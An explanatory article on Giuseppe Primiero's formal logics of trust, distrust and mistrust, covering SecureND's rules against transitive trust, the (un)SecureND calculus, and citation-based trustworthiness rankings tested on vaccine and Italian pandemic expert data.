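# Giuseppe Primiero's formal logics of trust, distrust and mistrust in computational systems

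## How does SecureND stop trust from passing unnoticed from one agent to another?

Giuseppe Primiero is a logician at the University of Milan who builds formal models of trust for both computer systems and people. Since 2014, he and several co-authors have developed a family of logics in which an agent must derive, by explicit rules, that it trusts a message before it can pass it on. An agent is any party that sends or receives messages, such as a person, a program, a server or a software repository. Primiero and Raimondi introduced the first logic, SecureND, in a four-page conference paper, *A typed natural deduction calculus to reason about secure trust* (2014). The later logics add responses to conflicting information and, since 2025, degrees of conviction.

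### The transitive trust problem

Suppose Alice trusts Bob and Bob trusts Carol. If trust is transitive, Alice trusts Carol too, even if she has never heard of Carol and cannot find out whom Bob deals with. Trust involves risk, so Alice now carries a risk that Bob accepted on her behalf. Bruce Christianson (2013), in *Living in an Impossible World*, calls this the promiscuous transitivity of trust. In the 1990s, he and William Harbison had already argued in *Why isn't trust transitive?* against accounts of trust that let one party add to another's trust assumptions without the other's agreement.

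In one of Christianson's examples, Bob takes his car to Carol's garage, gets excellent service and honestly recommends her to Alice. Carol treats Bob so well because she would like to go out with him, so Alice gets an inferior deal although nobody has lied to her. In a second example, from cryptography, Edwina wants the public key of George, whom she has never met, and asks her certification authority for it. That authority does not have the key and turns to the one above it, which does not have it either and depends on a third, which does. Edwina can accept the key only if she assumes that each authority trusts the next. The same reasoning applies to every client, so each of them ends up trusting the entire tree of authorities.

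Christianson separates trust from reliance. If Alice relies on Bob to do something and Bob relies on Carol, then Alice relies on Carol whether she knows it or not, and no system of rules will change that. But Alice may be able to check the result, for example by rerunning a public test on software that Bob has certified, and then her reliance does not expose her in the way that trust does. The rules of a logic of trust can govern what Alice accepts without checking, and from whom.

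### What access-control models do with trust

Access control in computer security determines who may read or change what, and its standard models mostly fix in advance who is trusted. In the Bell-LaPadula model, developed in the 1970s and used as the basis for many military systems, every user or program has a clearance and every file a classification. A program may not read a file above its clearance ("no read up") or write to one below it ("no write down"). Sandhu's *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (1993) explains that the ban on writing down defends against Trojan horses, such as a text editor that runs at the Secret level and quietly copies what it reads into an unclassified file. Some programs are exempt from the ban. These are the model's "trusted subjects", a term that McLean's *A Comment on the "Basic Security Theorem" of Bell and LaPadula* defines only by that exemption. Trust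 is thus a standing privilege of a user or program and is not tied to any particular message.

*Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) instead has administrators attach permissions to roles. Users acquire permissions by holding roles, and senior roles inherit the permissions of junior ones. Primiero and Raimondi describe role-based access control through two restrictions that protect the integrity of data, "no write up" and "no read down", and consider a resource in the model trustworthy when nobody can change it without authority. Sandhu attributes this pair of restrictions to a different model, Kenneth Biba's. Primiero and Raimondi acknowledge extensions of role-based control that compute trust from time, place or a user's past behaviour, but they find that none of these models has an explicit step at which one agent accepts a resource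 from another.

The older models also build in transitivity. Sandhu presents it as an axiom of information flow: if information may go from one security class to a second, and from the second to a third, it may go directly from the first to the third. He mentions a counterexample, in which secret information may reach the public only through a process that sanitises it, but says designers typically handle such cases as exceptions outside the framework.

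### Trust as a function on messages

In *A Logic of Negative Trust* (2020), Primiero gives two reasons for avoiding the obvious notation for trust, a relation between two agents written trust(A, B). This notation makes it easy to infer that Alice trusts Carol because Alice trusts Bob and Bob trusts Carol. It also covers everything Bob sends, so the logic needs extra devices to express that Alice trusts Bob about train times but not about medicine. Primiero and Kosolosky make a similar point in *The Semantics of Untrustworthiness* by contrasting trust(A, B) with trust_A(Action_B), where Alice trusts something Bob does, such as sending one piece of information.

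Both rest on an analysis by Primiero and Taddeo (2012), in *A modal type theory for formalizing trusted communications*. They treat trust as a second-order property, meaning a property of a relation, rather than as a relation between agents. The relation is communication, as when Bob sends Alice a message, and trust is a way in which that communication can take place. Trust saves the receiver effort, because she neither does the work herself nor supervises the person who does. Their example is an article on molecular biology by more than a hundred biologists, none of whom can justify the whole of it. Each accepts the others' contributions without being able to test them, and these acts of communication have the property of trust.

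SecureND turns trust from a property into a function that applies to a message an agent has read. The function succeeds if the agent can validly add the message to what it already holds. This differs from the 2012 account, in which the receiver accepts the message without checking whether it is true, but the two are compatible because the new test checks only whether the message fits. From 2016 onwards, fitting means being consistent with the agent's other information. Applying trust to messages also removes the usual route to transitivity. A relation can be transitive only if the same kind of thing can be in both second and first place, as Bob is in "Alice trusts Bob" and "Bob trusts Carol". A message cannot trust anything, so trust in a message cannot pass along in this way.

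### Profiles, judgements and ranks

A message is a formula labelled with the name of the agent who issued it, so φ^B is the message φ from B. Agent A's profile, Γ^A, is the set of formulas that A currently holds. (The 2014 paper calls messages "resources" and profiles "protocols".) A judgement has the form Γ^A ⊢ φ^B, which means that B's message φ holds under A's profile. A semicolon joins material from different agents, so Γ^A;φ^B is A's profile with B's message added to it.

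SecureND ranks agents in a transitive order, where A ≤ B means, somewhat counterintuitively, that A has the *higher* privileges. An agent can always read and write its own messages and read those of any agent below it. It can write a lower agent's messages only if it trusts them, and no general principle gives it that trust. To write φ^B is to make B's message available to others, whereas in Bell-LaPadula a program writes to a file at some level of secrecy.

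SecureND is a natural deduction system, which means that each logical operator has rules for introducing it into a proof and eliminating it. Each rule has premises above a line and a conclusion below, which may be written down once the premises have been derived. The introduction rule for "and" combines a formula derived under A's profile with another derived under B's, giving their conjunction under the two profiles together. To introduce "if … then", one adds φ to the profile as an assumption, derives ψ, and concludes φ → ψ without the assumption. A derivation is a tree of such steps in which every conclusion can be traced back to what it depends on.

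The three rules that make SecureND a logic of trust are these, where "wf" (well-formed) marks a valid profile and A ranks at least as high as B:

```
      Γ^A ⊢ wf
  ─────────────────  read
   Γ^A ⊢ Read(φ^B)


   Γ^A ⊢ Read(φ^B)     Γ^A;φ^B ⊢ wf
  ──────────────────────────────────  trust
          Γ^A ⊢ Trust(φ^B)


   Γ^A ⊢ Read(φ^B)     Γ^A ⊢ Trust(φ^B)
  ──────────────────────────────────────  write
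            Γ^A ⊢ Write(φ^B)
```

Under the first rule, an agent with a valid profile can read any message from an agent of lower rank. Under the second, an agent trusts a message it can read if its profile would still be valid with the message added. Under the third, an agent that can both read and trust a message can write it.

Reading a message therefore requires almost nothing, so whether A trusts it depends on the second premise of the trust rule, valid extension. Primiero and Raimondi explain valid extension as "resource typability", meaning that the enlarged profile must still count as a collection of resources for A. They say little about when it would not. The 2014 language has no negation, so two messages in it cannot contradict each other, and in practice only the policy of the system using the calculus can keep a message out.

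### The derivation for Alice, Bob and Carol

Primiero and Raimondi apply the rules to the problem they began with. Let φ be a message from Bob and ψ a message from Carol. In the garage story, φ might be Bob's recommendation and ψ Carol's statement that the brakes are fine. Alice ranks above Bob, and Bob ranks above Carol.

| Line | Judgement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Γ^A ⊢ Read(φ^B) | Alice can read Bob's message |
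| 2 | Γ^A ⊢ Trust(φ^B) | the message can join her profile |
| 3 | Γ^A ⊢ Write(φ^B) | write, from 1 and 2 |
| 4 | φ^B ⊢ Read(ψ^C) | Bob can read Carol's message |
| 5 | φ^B ⊢ Trust(ψ^C) | the message can join his profile |
| 6 | φ^B ⊢ Write(ψ^C) | write, from 4 and 5 |
| 7 | Γ^A ⊢ φ^B → Write(ψ^C) | from 3 and 6 |
| 8 | Γ^A ⊢ φ^B → Trust(ψ^C) | a new premise, about Alice |
| 9 | Γ^A;φ^B ⊢ Write(ψ^C) | from 7 and 8 |

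Lines 1 to 3 concern Alice and Bob, and lines 4 to 6 repeat the pattern for Bob and Carol, with φ^B standing in for Bob's profile. Line 7 joins the two halves to show that, under Alice's profile, Carol's message can be written *if* Bob's message is in place. This is a fact about Bob's dealings, and Alice can record it without accepting anything from Carol.

In SecureND the derivation stops at line 7 until someone supplies line 8, which states, under Alice's own profile, that Carol's message is trustworthy given Bob's. If trust were transitive, Alice could continue without line 8. Bob's trust in Carol at line 5 cannot replace it, because that trust is stated under Bob's profile. Once line 8 is supplied, Alice reaches line 9 and can write ψ^C herself. In the garage story, she may note that Bob's recommendation comes with Carol's claim about the brakes, but she cannot repeat that claim as something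 she accepts until she has admitted it herself.

The last two inferences are the weakest part of the presentation. Primiero and Raimondi label them →-introduction and →-elimination, but neither is an instance of the arrow rules they list. The listed introduction rule has one premise, while the step to line 7 has two. The listed elimination rule is ordinary modus ponens, which derives ψ from φ → ψ and φ. Its second premise would be Γ^A ⊢ φ^B, which doesn't mention trust in Carol. If that rule also covered Carol's messages, line 7 and Alice's possession of φ^B would yield line 9 directly, and line 8 would be unnecessary. (Primiero's general version of 2020 does apply the arrow rules to a third agent, also without a trust premise.) A condition in the paper's prose holds Carol's message back: Alice's profile must be able to take in Bob's message and Carol's together. On that reading the example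 works, but the safeguard is in the extension of profiles, so a programmer who coded only the printed rules could miss it.

### Weakening, cut and the security theorems

Two general rules of logic affect how messages spread. The first is weakening. In most logics, a conclusion still holds when assumptions are added, so whatever follows from Γ also follows from Γ together with ψ. Between agents, unrestricted weakening would allow anyone's messages to be added to Alice's profile. Primiero and Raimondi restrict it by rank. When a higher agent takes in a lower agent's messages, its earlier conclusions survive provided it can read those messages. When a lower agent takes in a higher agent's messages, it must trust each of them. The 2020 version also requires trust when a higher agent takes in a lower agent's messages. Logicians call a system substructural when it limits rules of this kind, and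 here the limit means that a profile can grow only through steps recorded in the proof.

The second rule is cut, which chains two derivations through an intermediate formula. If φ follows from Γ, and ψ follows from Δ together with φ, then ψ follows from Γ and Δ. The intermediate φ has vanished from the conclusion, much as Bob vanishes when one concludes that Alice trusts Carol. SecureND has a downward form of cut and two upward forms, of which the first is shown here:

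```
   Γ^A ⊢ φ^B     Γ^B, φ^B ⊢ ψ^B
  ──────────────────────────────  downward cut
          Γ^A;Γ^B ⊢ ψ^B


   Γ^A ⊢ φ^A     Γ^B;φ^A ⊢ ψ^B
  ──────────────────────────────  upward cut
          Γ^A;Γ^B ⊢ ψ^B
```

In the downward form, the intermediate message belongs to B, the lower agent. In the upward form shown, B's profile gains a message from A, which ranks above B. In the other upward form, it gains A's whole profile. Eliminating a cut means transforming any proof that uses it into a proof of the same conclusion without it, which shows that no conclusion can be proved only by using the cut.

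Primiero and Raimondi prove that one can always eliminate a downward cut by replacing it with valid extensions of profiles, and that one can eliminate an upward cut if and only if the agents involved have been granted the appropriate trust. From these two theorems they derive a third, that operations that read and write are secure if and only if they include a trust step wherever the access runs upwards. Further theorems cover weakening, the removal of duplicate messages and the reordering of messages. Reordering messages from different agents also requires trust.

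In SecureND, a derivation is "secure" if it contains trust steps wherever the ranking requires them. It may still rest on a message that is false or from a dishonest sender, and a program that is supposed to follow the rules may not do so. In 1985, McLean made a related complaint about Bell and LaPadula's "Basic Security Theorem". He proved the same theorem for a model that let users copy secret information into unclassified files. Such a theorem is only as useful as its definition of security. SecureND's definition is modest, and its security result comes close to restating it.

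The theorem also fits the opening example less closely than one would expect. Every step in the table runs downwards, from Alice to Bob and from Bob to Carol, but the theorem requires trust only for upward access. The proof sketch even allows a higher agent to go to Write without the trust step. Alice's protection from Carol comes from the write rule and the condition on extending her profile. The theorem covers the opposite danger, that a low-ranking agent uses content from above.

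The paper's length explains some of this. Each theorem's proof is at most a paragraph long, usually an outline of an induction, and two of the cases end with the words "by the properties of SecureND". SecureND also has a library for Coq, a program that checks formal proofs. *Minimizing transitive trust threats in software management systems* (Boender, Primiero and Raimondi, 2015) developed the library further for software installation.

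SecureND allows chains of trust. Once line 8 is there, Carol's message reaches Alice, and an agent above Alice can take it from her by the same procedure. But if each of five agents in a chain contributes a message, the first agent needs four trust steps, whereas a transitive relation would require only one. A larger drawback is that Alice needs explicit information about whom Bob trusts. Primiero and Raimondi accept this, but Christianson doubts that she will always get it, since Bob may regard his trust assumptions as private. SecureND adopts the emphasis on local decisions in *Trust*, by Clarke, Christianson and Xiao, but *Trust* deals with strangers differently. Parties who already trust each other issue guarantees along the chain, so that Alice can deal with someone she neither knows nor trusts while the guarantor carries the risk. SecureND has no such guarantees, so if Bob will not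 say where his messages come from, Alice cannot complete line 8.

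## What is the difference between distrust and mistrust, and what has been proved about them?

SecureND has no negation, so messages in it cannot conflict. With negation, messages can conflict, and an agent can stay consistent either by rejecting the incoming message, which is distrust, or by giving up something in its own profile to make room for the message, which is mistrust. *A Calculus for Distrust and Mistrust* (Primiero, 2016) gives rules for both in a calculus called (un)SecureND. The general version of 2020 revises these rules and adds a semantics, a mathematical account of when a judgement is true.

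### Lies and honest mistakes

The distinction was originally between senders who make honest mistakes and senders who lie. In an article published online in 2013, Primiero and Kosolosky imagine that Alice is in London with Bob and has to catch a train to Brussels. Bob has checked the timetable and tells her that the train leaves at five, forgetting that the railway changes to its spring timetable that day. He also tells her to take a cab to the station, although he knows that the Tube is faster, because he is in love with her and wants her to miss the train. Alice takes the statement about the train for an honest mistake, so she mistrusts it and concludes that the train might leave at some other time. She takes the statement about the cab for a lie, so she distrusts it and concludes that the cab is not the best way.

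Primiero and Kosolosky compare mistrust and distrust to two kinds of adjective. Mistrust leaves a message open, just as an alleged assassin may or may not be an assassin. Distrust turns a message into its negation, as "fake" does in "fake banknote", which is not a banknote. They also give the example of a bank's server. If a client leaves a digit out of a birth date and a symbol out of a password, the server offers another try, which illustrates mistrust. If the birth date and password are in order but the PIN comes from somebody else's code generator, the server denies access, which illustrates distrust. On their account, denying a message requires knowing something about its subject, so a layperson can mistrust an expert but cannot distrust one.

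By 2020 distrust still means rejecting a message, but mistrust now applies to the receiver's own information. In Primiero's example of a sincere sender, Alice holds ¬d and receives d from Bob. Because she believes he is sincere, she concludes that her own information was an honest mistake and accepts d. In the earlier train story, she doubted Bob's message because the honest mistake was his. The papers of 2016 and 2020 both refer back to the earlier article for the distinction, and neither mentions the change. The condition about expertise is also gone, so any conflicting item in Alice's profile now entitles her to distrust.

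### The rules

The 2020 logic makes SecureND's "valid extension" precise by treating trust as a consistency check. Alice trusts a message she has read if it is consistent with her profile. A profile is inconsistent if it contains a formula and its negation, or if one formula in it implies the negation of another. The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction, and ¬φ abbreviates φ → ⊥.

Distrust has two rules, in which A again ranks at least as high as B:

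```
   Γ^A ⊢ Read(φ^B) → ⊥
  ──────────────────────  distrust introduction
   Γ^A ⊢ ¬Trust(φ^B)

   Γ^A ⊢ ¬Trust(φ^B)     Γ^A ⊢ ¬Trust(φ^B) → ψ^C
  ────────────────────────────────────────────────  distrust elimination
                 Γ^A ⊢ Write(ψ^C)
```

By the introduction rule, Alice does not trust a message if reading it leads to a contradiction. This premise needs to be interpreted charitably, because Alice can read Bob's message without contradicting herself, and the contradiction arises only when she adds its content to her profile. By the elimination rule, she can write whatever follows from her refusal to trust the message.

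The rules for mistrust change Alice's profile. Here φ^A is an item in it that implies ¬ψ, and Δ^A is what remains after she has deleted that item:

```
   Γ^A ⊢ Read(ψ^B) → ⊥     Δ^A;ψ^B ⊢ wf
  ───────────────────────────────────────  mistrust introduction
         Δ^A;ψ^B ⊢ ¬Trust(φ^A)

   Δ^A;ψ^B ⊢ ¬Trust(φ^A)     Γ^C;ψ^B ⊢ wf
  ─────────────────────────────────────────  mistrust elimination
          Δ^A;Γ^C ⊢ Trust(ψ^B)
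```

Under the introduction rule, Alice stops trusting her own φ if Bob's message is consistent with the reduced profile. The elimination rule then lets her trust Bob's message if it is also consistent with the profile of every agent C who ranks at least as high as Bob.

### One conflict, two derivations

Let φ be "the Brussels train leaves at five". Alice holds ¬φ and reads φ from Bob. She can now go either way:

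| Step | Alice distrusts Bob's message | Alice mistrusts her own |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Γ^A ⊢ Read(φ^B) → ⊥ | Γ^A ⊢ Read(φ^B) → ⊥ |
| 2 | Γ^A ⊢ ¬Trust(φ^B) | Δ^A;φ^B ⊢ wf |
| 3 | Γ^A ⊢ ¬Trust(φ^B) → ¬φ^A | Δ^A;φ^B ⊢ ¬Trust(¬φ^A) |
| 4 | Γ^A ⊢ Write(¬φ^A) | Γ^C;φ^B ⊢ wf, for every C above Bob |
| 5 | | Δ^A;Γ^C ⊢ Trust(φ^B) |

In the left column, her profile doesn't change, and step 3 requires nothing more from her because she already holds ¬φ. She ends by telling others that the train does not leave at five. In the right column, she deletes ¬φ, checks with the agents above Bob and ends by trusting him about the train. The rules don't determine which column she follows, although a designer can base the choice on rank or some other measure.

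Deletion can involve more formulas than the table suggests. Suppose Alice had derived ¬φ from two premises, that today is Sunday and that no train leaves at five on Sundays. If she deleted only ¬φ, she could derive it again. Primiero therefore lets her apply the introduction rule several times to remove more than one formula. The rules don't specify which of the two premises she should give up.

Step 4 is a weak form of confirmation. In 2016 Primiero wrote of higher agents who verify the new message, but the rule requires only that the message be consistent with what they hold. An agent who has never heard of the Brussels train meets that requirement just as the stationmaster does. Alice can also skip the step. Once she has deleted ¬φ, she can read Bob's message and it is consistent with her reduced profile, which is all the ordinary trust rule requires. Primiero describes the higher agents'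 formulas as "possibly required" for confirmation, so making the check compulsory would take a separate rule.

The 2016 calculus had a second elimination rule for when the check failed. If at least one agent above Bob contradicted him, Alice kept her original ¬φ and trusted it. If she was the only agent above Bob, mistrust reduced to distrust. The 2020 version has no rule specifically for a higher agent who agrees with Alice.

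### Why two refusals do not cancel out

In (un)SecureND, ¬¬Trust(φ) does not yield Trust(φ), whereas in classical logic two negations cancel. Primiero explains that ¬Trust can come from either distrust or mistrust. If Alice takes back her distrust of Bob's message, her profile is the same as before. If she takes back her mistrust of her own ¬φ, her profile no longer contains that formula. Either way, she has only lost a reason for refusing the message, and she still has to show that she can read it and that it is consistent with her profile. The underlying connectives behave similarly because they follow intuitionistic logic, in which showing that a claim cannot be refuted does not prove it.

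In one of Primiero's examples, two partners, Alice and Bob, have low self-esteem and rely heavily on each other. Alice gives up ¬φ and accepts φ on Bob's word. A source who ranks above both of them then reports ¬φ, so Alice drops φ and returns to her original view, and Bob can do the same. She recovers ¬φ through a new message and a new trust step, without cancelling any negations.

The 2016 calculus came closer to merging rejection with belief in the opposite. Under its ¬-distribution rule, an agent that does not trust φ from Bob trusts ¬φ from him. The rule assumes a finite stock of messages on which every agent can settle every question, and the 2020 version omits it. The corresponding principle is a theorem in the rival logic of Pezlar's *Computational trust as intuitionistic knowledge* (2026), which bases trust on verification, so that whatever one can verify one can trust. Not trusting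 φ then implies trusting ¬φ, and a further axiom that rules out trust in contradictions makes the two equivalent, leaving a single negative attitude. Pezlar's trust operator applies to propositions without naming agents, so it cannot separate Alice's information from Bob's, as mistrust in Primiero's sense requires.

### Negative trust multiplication

Negation also creates a new version of the transitivity problem. Suppose that Alice does not trust Bob and Bob does not trust Carol. If distrust behaves like a minus sign in multiplication, the two cancel and Alice ends up trusting Carol without good reason. Primiero calls this negative trust multiplication.

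(un)SecureND handles the problem by attaching each refusal to a message. Carol tells Bob that the train does not leave at five (¬φ). Bob's profile contradicts this, so he rejects it and writes φ. Alice's profile contradicts φ, so she rejects Bob's message. In the 2016 derivation, she can then trust Carol's ¬φ, but only with the extra premise that ¬φ^C is consistent with her profile.

The premise is easy to meet in this case. A consistent profile that rules out φ can take in ¬φ, so Alice will accept Carol's message whenever she has access to it. For a single disputed message, two refusals do end in acceptance, but they don't cause it, since Alice would accept ¬φ from Carol even if Bob had said nothing. The calculus blocks the step from the two refusals to trusting Carol generally. If Bob rejects what Carol says about trains and Alice rejects what Bob says about cabs, nothing follows about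 whether Alice trusts Carol. Primiero accordingly claims to have restricted negative trust multiplication, which is more accurate than saying that the calculus abolishes it.

### What Primiero proved

The limits on weakening have a clearer purpose here than in SecureND because messages can conflict. A single message added without the trust step could contradict an agent's profile, and the agent could then derive any formula. When Alice and Bob have both issued the same message, one copy may be dropped, but the copy from the higher-ranked agent must be kept.

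Primiero also proves that one can eliminate every cut by using only weakening and trust instead. The intermediate formula may now be a refusal, such as ¬Trust(φ^B). In several of the proof's six cases, Primiero uses weakening to get from the cut's second premise to its conclusion. Weakening adds Alice's profile but does not remove the intermediate message, so the step works if that message already belongs to Bob's profile. The definition of a profile supports this, though Primiero does not state it explicitly.

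The other main results connect derivations with models. A model gives each agent a series of states ordered in time, each containing what the agent holds at that moment. Alice can read φ from Bob if she has access to his information and he held φ at or before the moment she reads it. She trusts φ if she also has a later state that consistently includes it, and she writes φ if she then holds it as her own. Ordinarily, an agent keeps everything it holds, and a higher agent takes over what a lower one holds unless the higher agent already holds the opposite.

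The train breaks this pattern. Bob has a state with φ and Alice has a later state with ¬φ, and no state may contain both. A filter model restores order by removing one of the two:

- If Alice distrusts Bob's message, the model loses Bob's state with φ and gains a later one at which he trusts her ¬φ.
- If Alice mistrusts her own information, the model loses her state with ¬φ and gains a later one with φ.

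The derivation for distrust leaves Bob's profile unchanged, so he may go on believing in the five o'clock train. In the filter model, he adopts Alice's view. Primiero acknowledges that only one of two contradictory contents holds in any such model, and that a different filter would keep the other. Filter models therefore represent how a conflict ends, but they cannot represent two agents who continue to disagree, which is a common outcome of distrust.

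Soundness means that the rules never prove anything that fails in the models. Here it holds for classes of filter models that keep the same states. A derivation in which Alice distrusts Bob is sound for the models that remove his state, and one in which she gives way to him is sound for those that remove hers. The theorem therefore guarantees that Alice reasons correctly from either choice.

Completeness is the converse: if a message is valid in the filter models, some branch of a derivation ends in it. Primiero argues by contradiction. If a valid message had no derivation, one could build a filter model in which some agent distrusts or mistrusts it and the state that contained it is gone, so it would not have been valid. The argument seems to assume that a message without a derivation must conflict with something. But an agent may have no information about it, and the 2020 calculus does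 not include the rule of ¬-distribution, which would rule this out.

Much of the difficulty comes from having two orderings, one of agents by rank and one of states by time, with twenty conditions to govern them. Primiero names simplifying these models as a main task for future work and suggests merging the two orderings into one relation. Access would then depend on time, which would suit servers that restrict access to their data during an upgrade but would be a drawback wherever rank and time are independent.

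### Where the intentions went

Primiero introduces distrust as a response to deliberate falsehood and mistrust as a response to sincerity, but neither deliberate falsehood nor sincerity appears in the rules. Both introduction rules start from the premise that a message conflicts with Alice's profile, and they differ only in how she responds to the conflict.

This affects the cases that motivated the distinction. Suppose Alice is sure Bob is lying about the cab but knows nothing about London traffic. His advice contradicts nothing she holds, so it passes the consistency check and she trusts it. Primiero and Kosolosky could handle this case, because in their account Alice disregards Bob's advice if he gives no reason for it and she suspects him of withholding one on purpose. The consistency check also lets Alice derive distrust when Bob makes an honest mistake that conflicts with her profile,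 just as validly as if he had lied.

The derivation for negative trust multiplication shows the same gap. In 2016, Primiero describes it as a case where everyone is trying to deceive the person they write to. But Bob writes φ because his own profile supports it, so formally he is sincere. When comparing (un)SecureND with another logic in the 2020 paper, Primiero states that both assume "agents are honest with respect to the information they share".

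The best defence is that the sender's intentions matter when choosing between the rules. Primiero and Kosolosky explicitly set aside how Alice reaches her assessment of Bob and study only how she should act on it. They leave a framework for expressing her reasons to later research. This may be an advantage for software, since a repository can hold an incompatible package without any harmful intent. *A logic for reasoning about (negative) trust under uncertainty* (Doneda, Genco and Primiero, 2025) defines the two responses by what happens to the agent's opinions when a new one conflicts with them, and no longer by the sender's intentions. "Rejection" and "revision" would describe the rules of 2016 and 2020 better than "distrust" and "mistrust" do.

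The same point weakens one of Primiero's criticisms of earlier work. Marsh and Dibben's *Trust, Untrust, Distrust and Mistrust* (2005) places several attitudes on a numerical scale. In Primiero's summary, untrust is little trust, distrust is no trust, and mistrust is trust that turned out to be misplaced. Primiero objects that the scale leaves out the reasons for these evaluations, but so do the rules of (un)SecureND. The rules do have the advantage of specifying what happens to the message and to the receiver's profile, which a low score does not. But the scale can represent little trust, whereas in (un)SecureND a message either fits the profile or does not.

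## How does an agent decide whether to reject a message or change its own mind?

The 2020 rules don't specify whether Alice should distrust a conflicting message or give up her own view. Primiero and his co-authors have proposed three ways to decide. The first uses the agents' rank, the second uses a score computed from how sources cite each other, and the third combines the strength of Alice's convictions with how often the message has appeared.

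### Rank

Primiero suggests using the logic's existing order of agents. The highest agent always distrusts, and an agent that reads from higher sources always mistrusts. For everyone else, the choice depends on the context.

This suits a company whose central server should override a laptop's settings. But rank in these logics measures privileges, not knowledge, so a system administrator would overrule the stationmaster about the Brussels train. The default for mistrust also needs a more permissive access policy, because under the read rule an agent never reads from a higher source. Primiero assumes such a policy, without stating it, in his example of the two partners with low self-esteem, who both accept a correction from above.

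### A ranking built from citations

In 2019, Ceolin and Primiero, in *A Granular Approach to Source Trustworthiness for Negative Trust Assessment*, replaced the fixed order with one computed from the sources' behaviour. Each source S gets three scores:

```
reputation        =  (positive assessments of S + 1) / (all assessments of S + 2)
popularity        =  (sources that cite S + 1) / (all sources + 2)
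knowledgeability  =  (sources that S cites + 1) / (all sources + 2)
```

The added 1 and 2 stop a few assessments from pushing a reputation to an extreme, and give a source that nobody has assessed a reputation of 0.5. Popularity counts every citation, including hostile ones. Knowledgeability is meant to measure how many other views a source knows. The trustworthiness of S is the average of the three scores, or another combination weighted to suit the application.

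If Alice ranks above Bob, she distrusts a message from him that conflicts with her profile. If she ranks below him, she looks at all the sources above her and follows one of four strategies:

- **Weak mistrust:** she accepts the message if at least one of them holds it.
- **Majority mistrust:** she accepts it if more of them hold it than do not.
- **Weighted mistrust:** she accepts it if those who hold it have a higher average score than the rest.
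- **Complete mistrust:** she accepts it only if they all hold it.

Ceolin and Primiero state that when every source reads all those above it, the whole group converges on the top source's view, even if most began with the opposite view.

They tried the ranking on ten articles about the 2015 measles outbreak at Disneyland in California, which had set off an argument about vaccination. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) came first with 0.46, and Age of Autism, an anti-vaccine website, came second with 0.33. *The New York Times* scored 0.25, the same as the conspiracy website InfoWars. The CDC had the lowest possible knowledgeability, 0.08, because it cited none of the other sources. A public health agency that publishes its own data has little reason to cite bloggers, so this score reflects the citation habits of a type of publication more than what a source knows.

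Ceolin and Primiero compared the ranking with quality ratings from an earlier user study. The plain average of the three scores had a correlation of only 0.2 with the ratings. When they chose the weights by linear regression on those same ratings, the correlation rose to 0.6, as expected when fitting three weights to ten articles. They then fitted the weights on two thirds of the articles and predicted ratings for the remaining third, in rotation. The authors' version of the paper reports correlations of −0.87 and −0.76 for this test, depending on the measure. Ceolin and Primiero call these results promising, so the minus signs may be misprints. If the signs are correct, the model tended to predict high ratings for the articles that users rated low. The evidence would be weak in either case because each test group had only three or four articles.

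Another example applies the strategies to a newcomer that ranks above only the lowest source, Heavy.com. The newcomer first rejects Heavy.com's support for vaccination. It then comes to support vaccination under weak or majority mistrust, but not under complete mistrust, because three of the higher sources are opposed. That first rejection doesn't follow from the rules. Distrust requires a conflict, and the newcomer has no view for Heavy.com to contradict, so it should trust the message. Weak mistrust is also unstable here, because once the newcomer supports vaccination, a single higher-ranked opponent is enough to change its mind again.

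### The Italian medical experts

A larger study applied the ranking to the public debate among Italian medical experts about SARS-CoV-2. Ceolin, Doneda and Primiero (2021) gave the first results in *Computable Trustworthiness Ranking of Medical Experts in Italy during the SARS-CoV-19 Pandemic*, and Primiero, Ceolin and Doneda (2023) extended them in *A computational model for assessing experts’ trustworthiness*. They collected 90 articles published in 12 newspapers between March 2020 and March 2021, and coded by hand how 23 experts cited one another. In the first two periods, the disputed statement was that the situation was critical, and in the third, that Italy needed a national lockdown.

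Each expert's initial ranking of the others was based on whom that expert had praised or criticised in the first period. After that, the model computed a shared ranking and resolved each conflict in favour of the higher-ranked expert. The formulas differed slightly from those of 2019, and popularity could now exceed 1. In the third period, the expert labelled Ξ came first in trustworthiness with a score of 1.53, while the next expert scored 0.46. Eleven experts had cited Ξ, seven of them critically, and this criticism had put Ξ first.

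Primiero and colleagues corrected part of this in a second version, which discounts self-citations and repeated statements. Ξ's score fell to 0.32 but was still the highest. A third version adds fact-checking. The only usable published fact-check, from June 2020, contradicted the claim that the situation was not critical. For the first period, experts who had made that claim received a 0, those who had said the opposite received a 1, and those who had said nothing received 0.5. In the second period, this single verdict had about 96% of the weight and almost reversed the ranking. Expert A, who had ranked first, fell from 0.31 to 0.006, while expert B rose from 0.17 to 0.975. Primiero and colleagues warn that such all-or-nothing verdicts could make scientific opinion conform to whatever is currently accepted.

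To evaluate the ranking, they compared the experts' opinions with opinion polls, both with and without weighting each expert by trustworthiness:

| Period | Statement | Experts, weighted | Experts, unweighted | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March–July 2020 | situation critical | 51% | 56% | 61% |
| July–September 2020 | situation critical | 32% | 50% | 59% |
| January–March 2021 | lockdown required | 29% | 47% | 50% |

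The unweighted average was closer to public opinion every time. Ceolin and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the data, since newspapers covered some experts only in some periods and gave others too much space. They suggest that the overrepresented experts may anticipate public opinion in the next period. But agreement with the public would not show that the top-ranked experts were reliable, and the poll used for the first period measured people's worries about the pandemic, which is a different question. Neither paper compares the model's results with cases in which an expert changed sides. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether the ranking predicts, or improves, the choice between distrust and mistrust.

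### Degrees of conviction

In September 2025, Doneda and colleagues published a logic that uses no ranking, designed for settings such as social networks, where information flows freely and no hierarchy controls access. An opinion in this logic is a formula with a conviction value from 0 to 1. The value measures how convinced the agent is, which may differ from the probability that the opinion is true and from how forcefully the agent states it. An agent who holds φ at 0.1 holds ¬φ at 0.9. Agents can write only opinions they hold above 0.5, since writing anything lower amounts to asserting the negation.

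Conflict has a degree too, the inconsistency value, which Alice can calculate in four steps:

1. She replaces every opinion she holds below 0.5 with its negation, so that φ at 0.1 becomes ¬φ at 0.9.
2. She finds each minimal set of her opinions that contradicts the new message. In a minimal set, every opinion is needed for the contradiction.
3. For each set, she multiplies the conviction values of its members and of the message.
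4. She takes the largest product.

Suppose Alice believes with conviction 0.9 that today is Sunday and with conviction 0.8 that no train leaves at five on Sundays. Bob tells her, with conviction 0.9, that a train leaves at five today. Alice's two opinions contradict Bob's message only when taken together, and the inconsistency value is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648.

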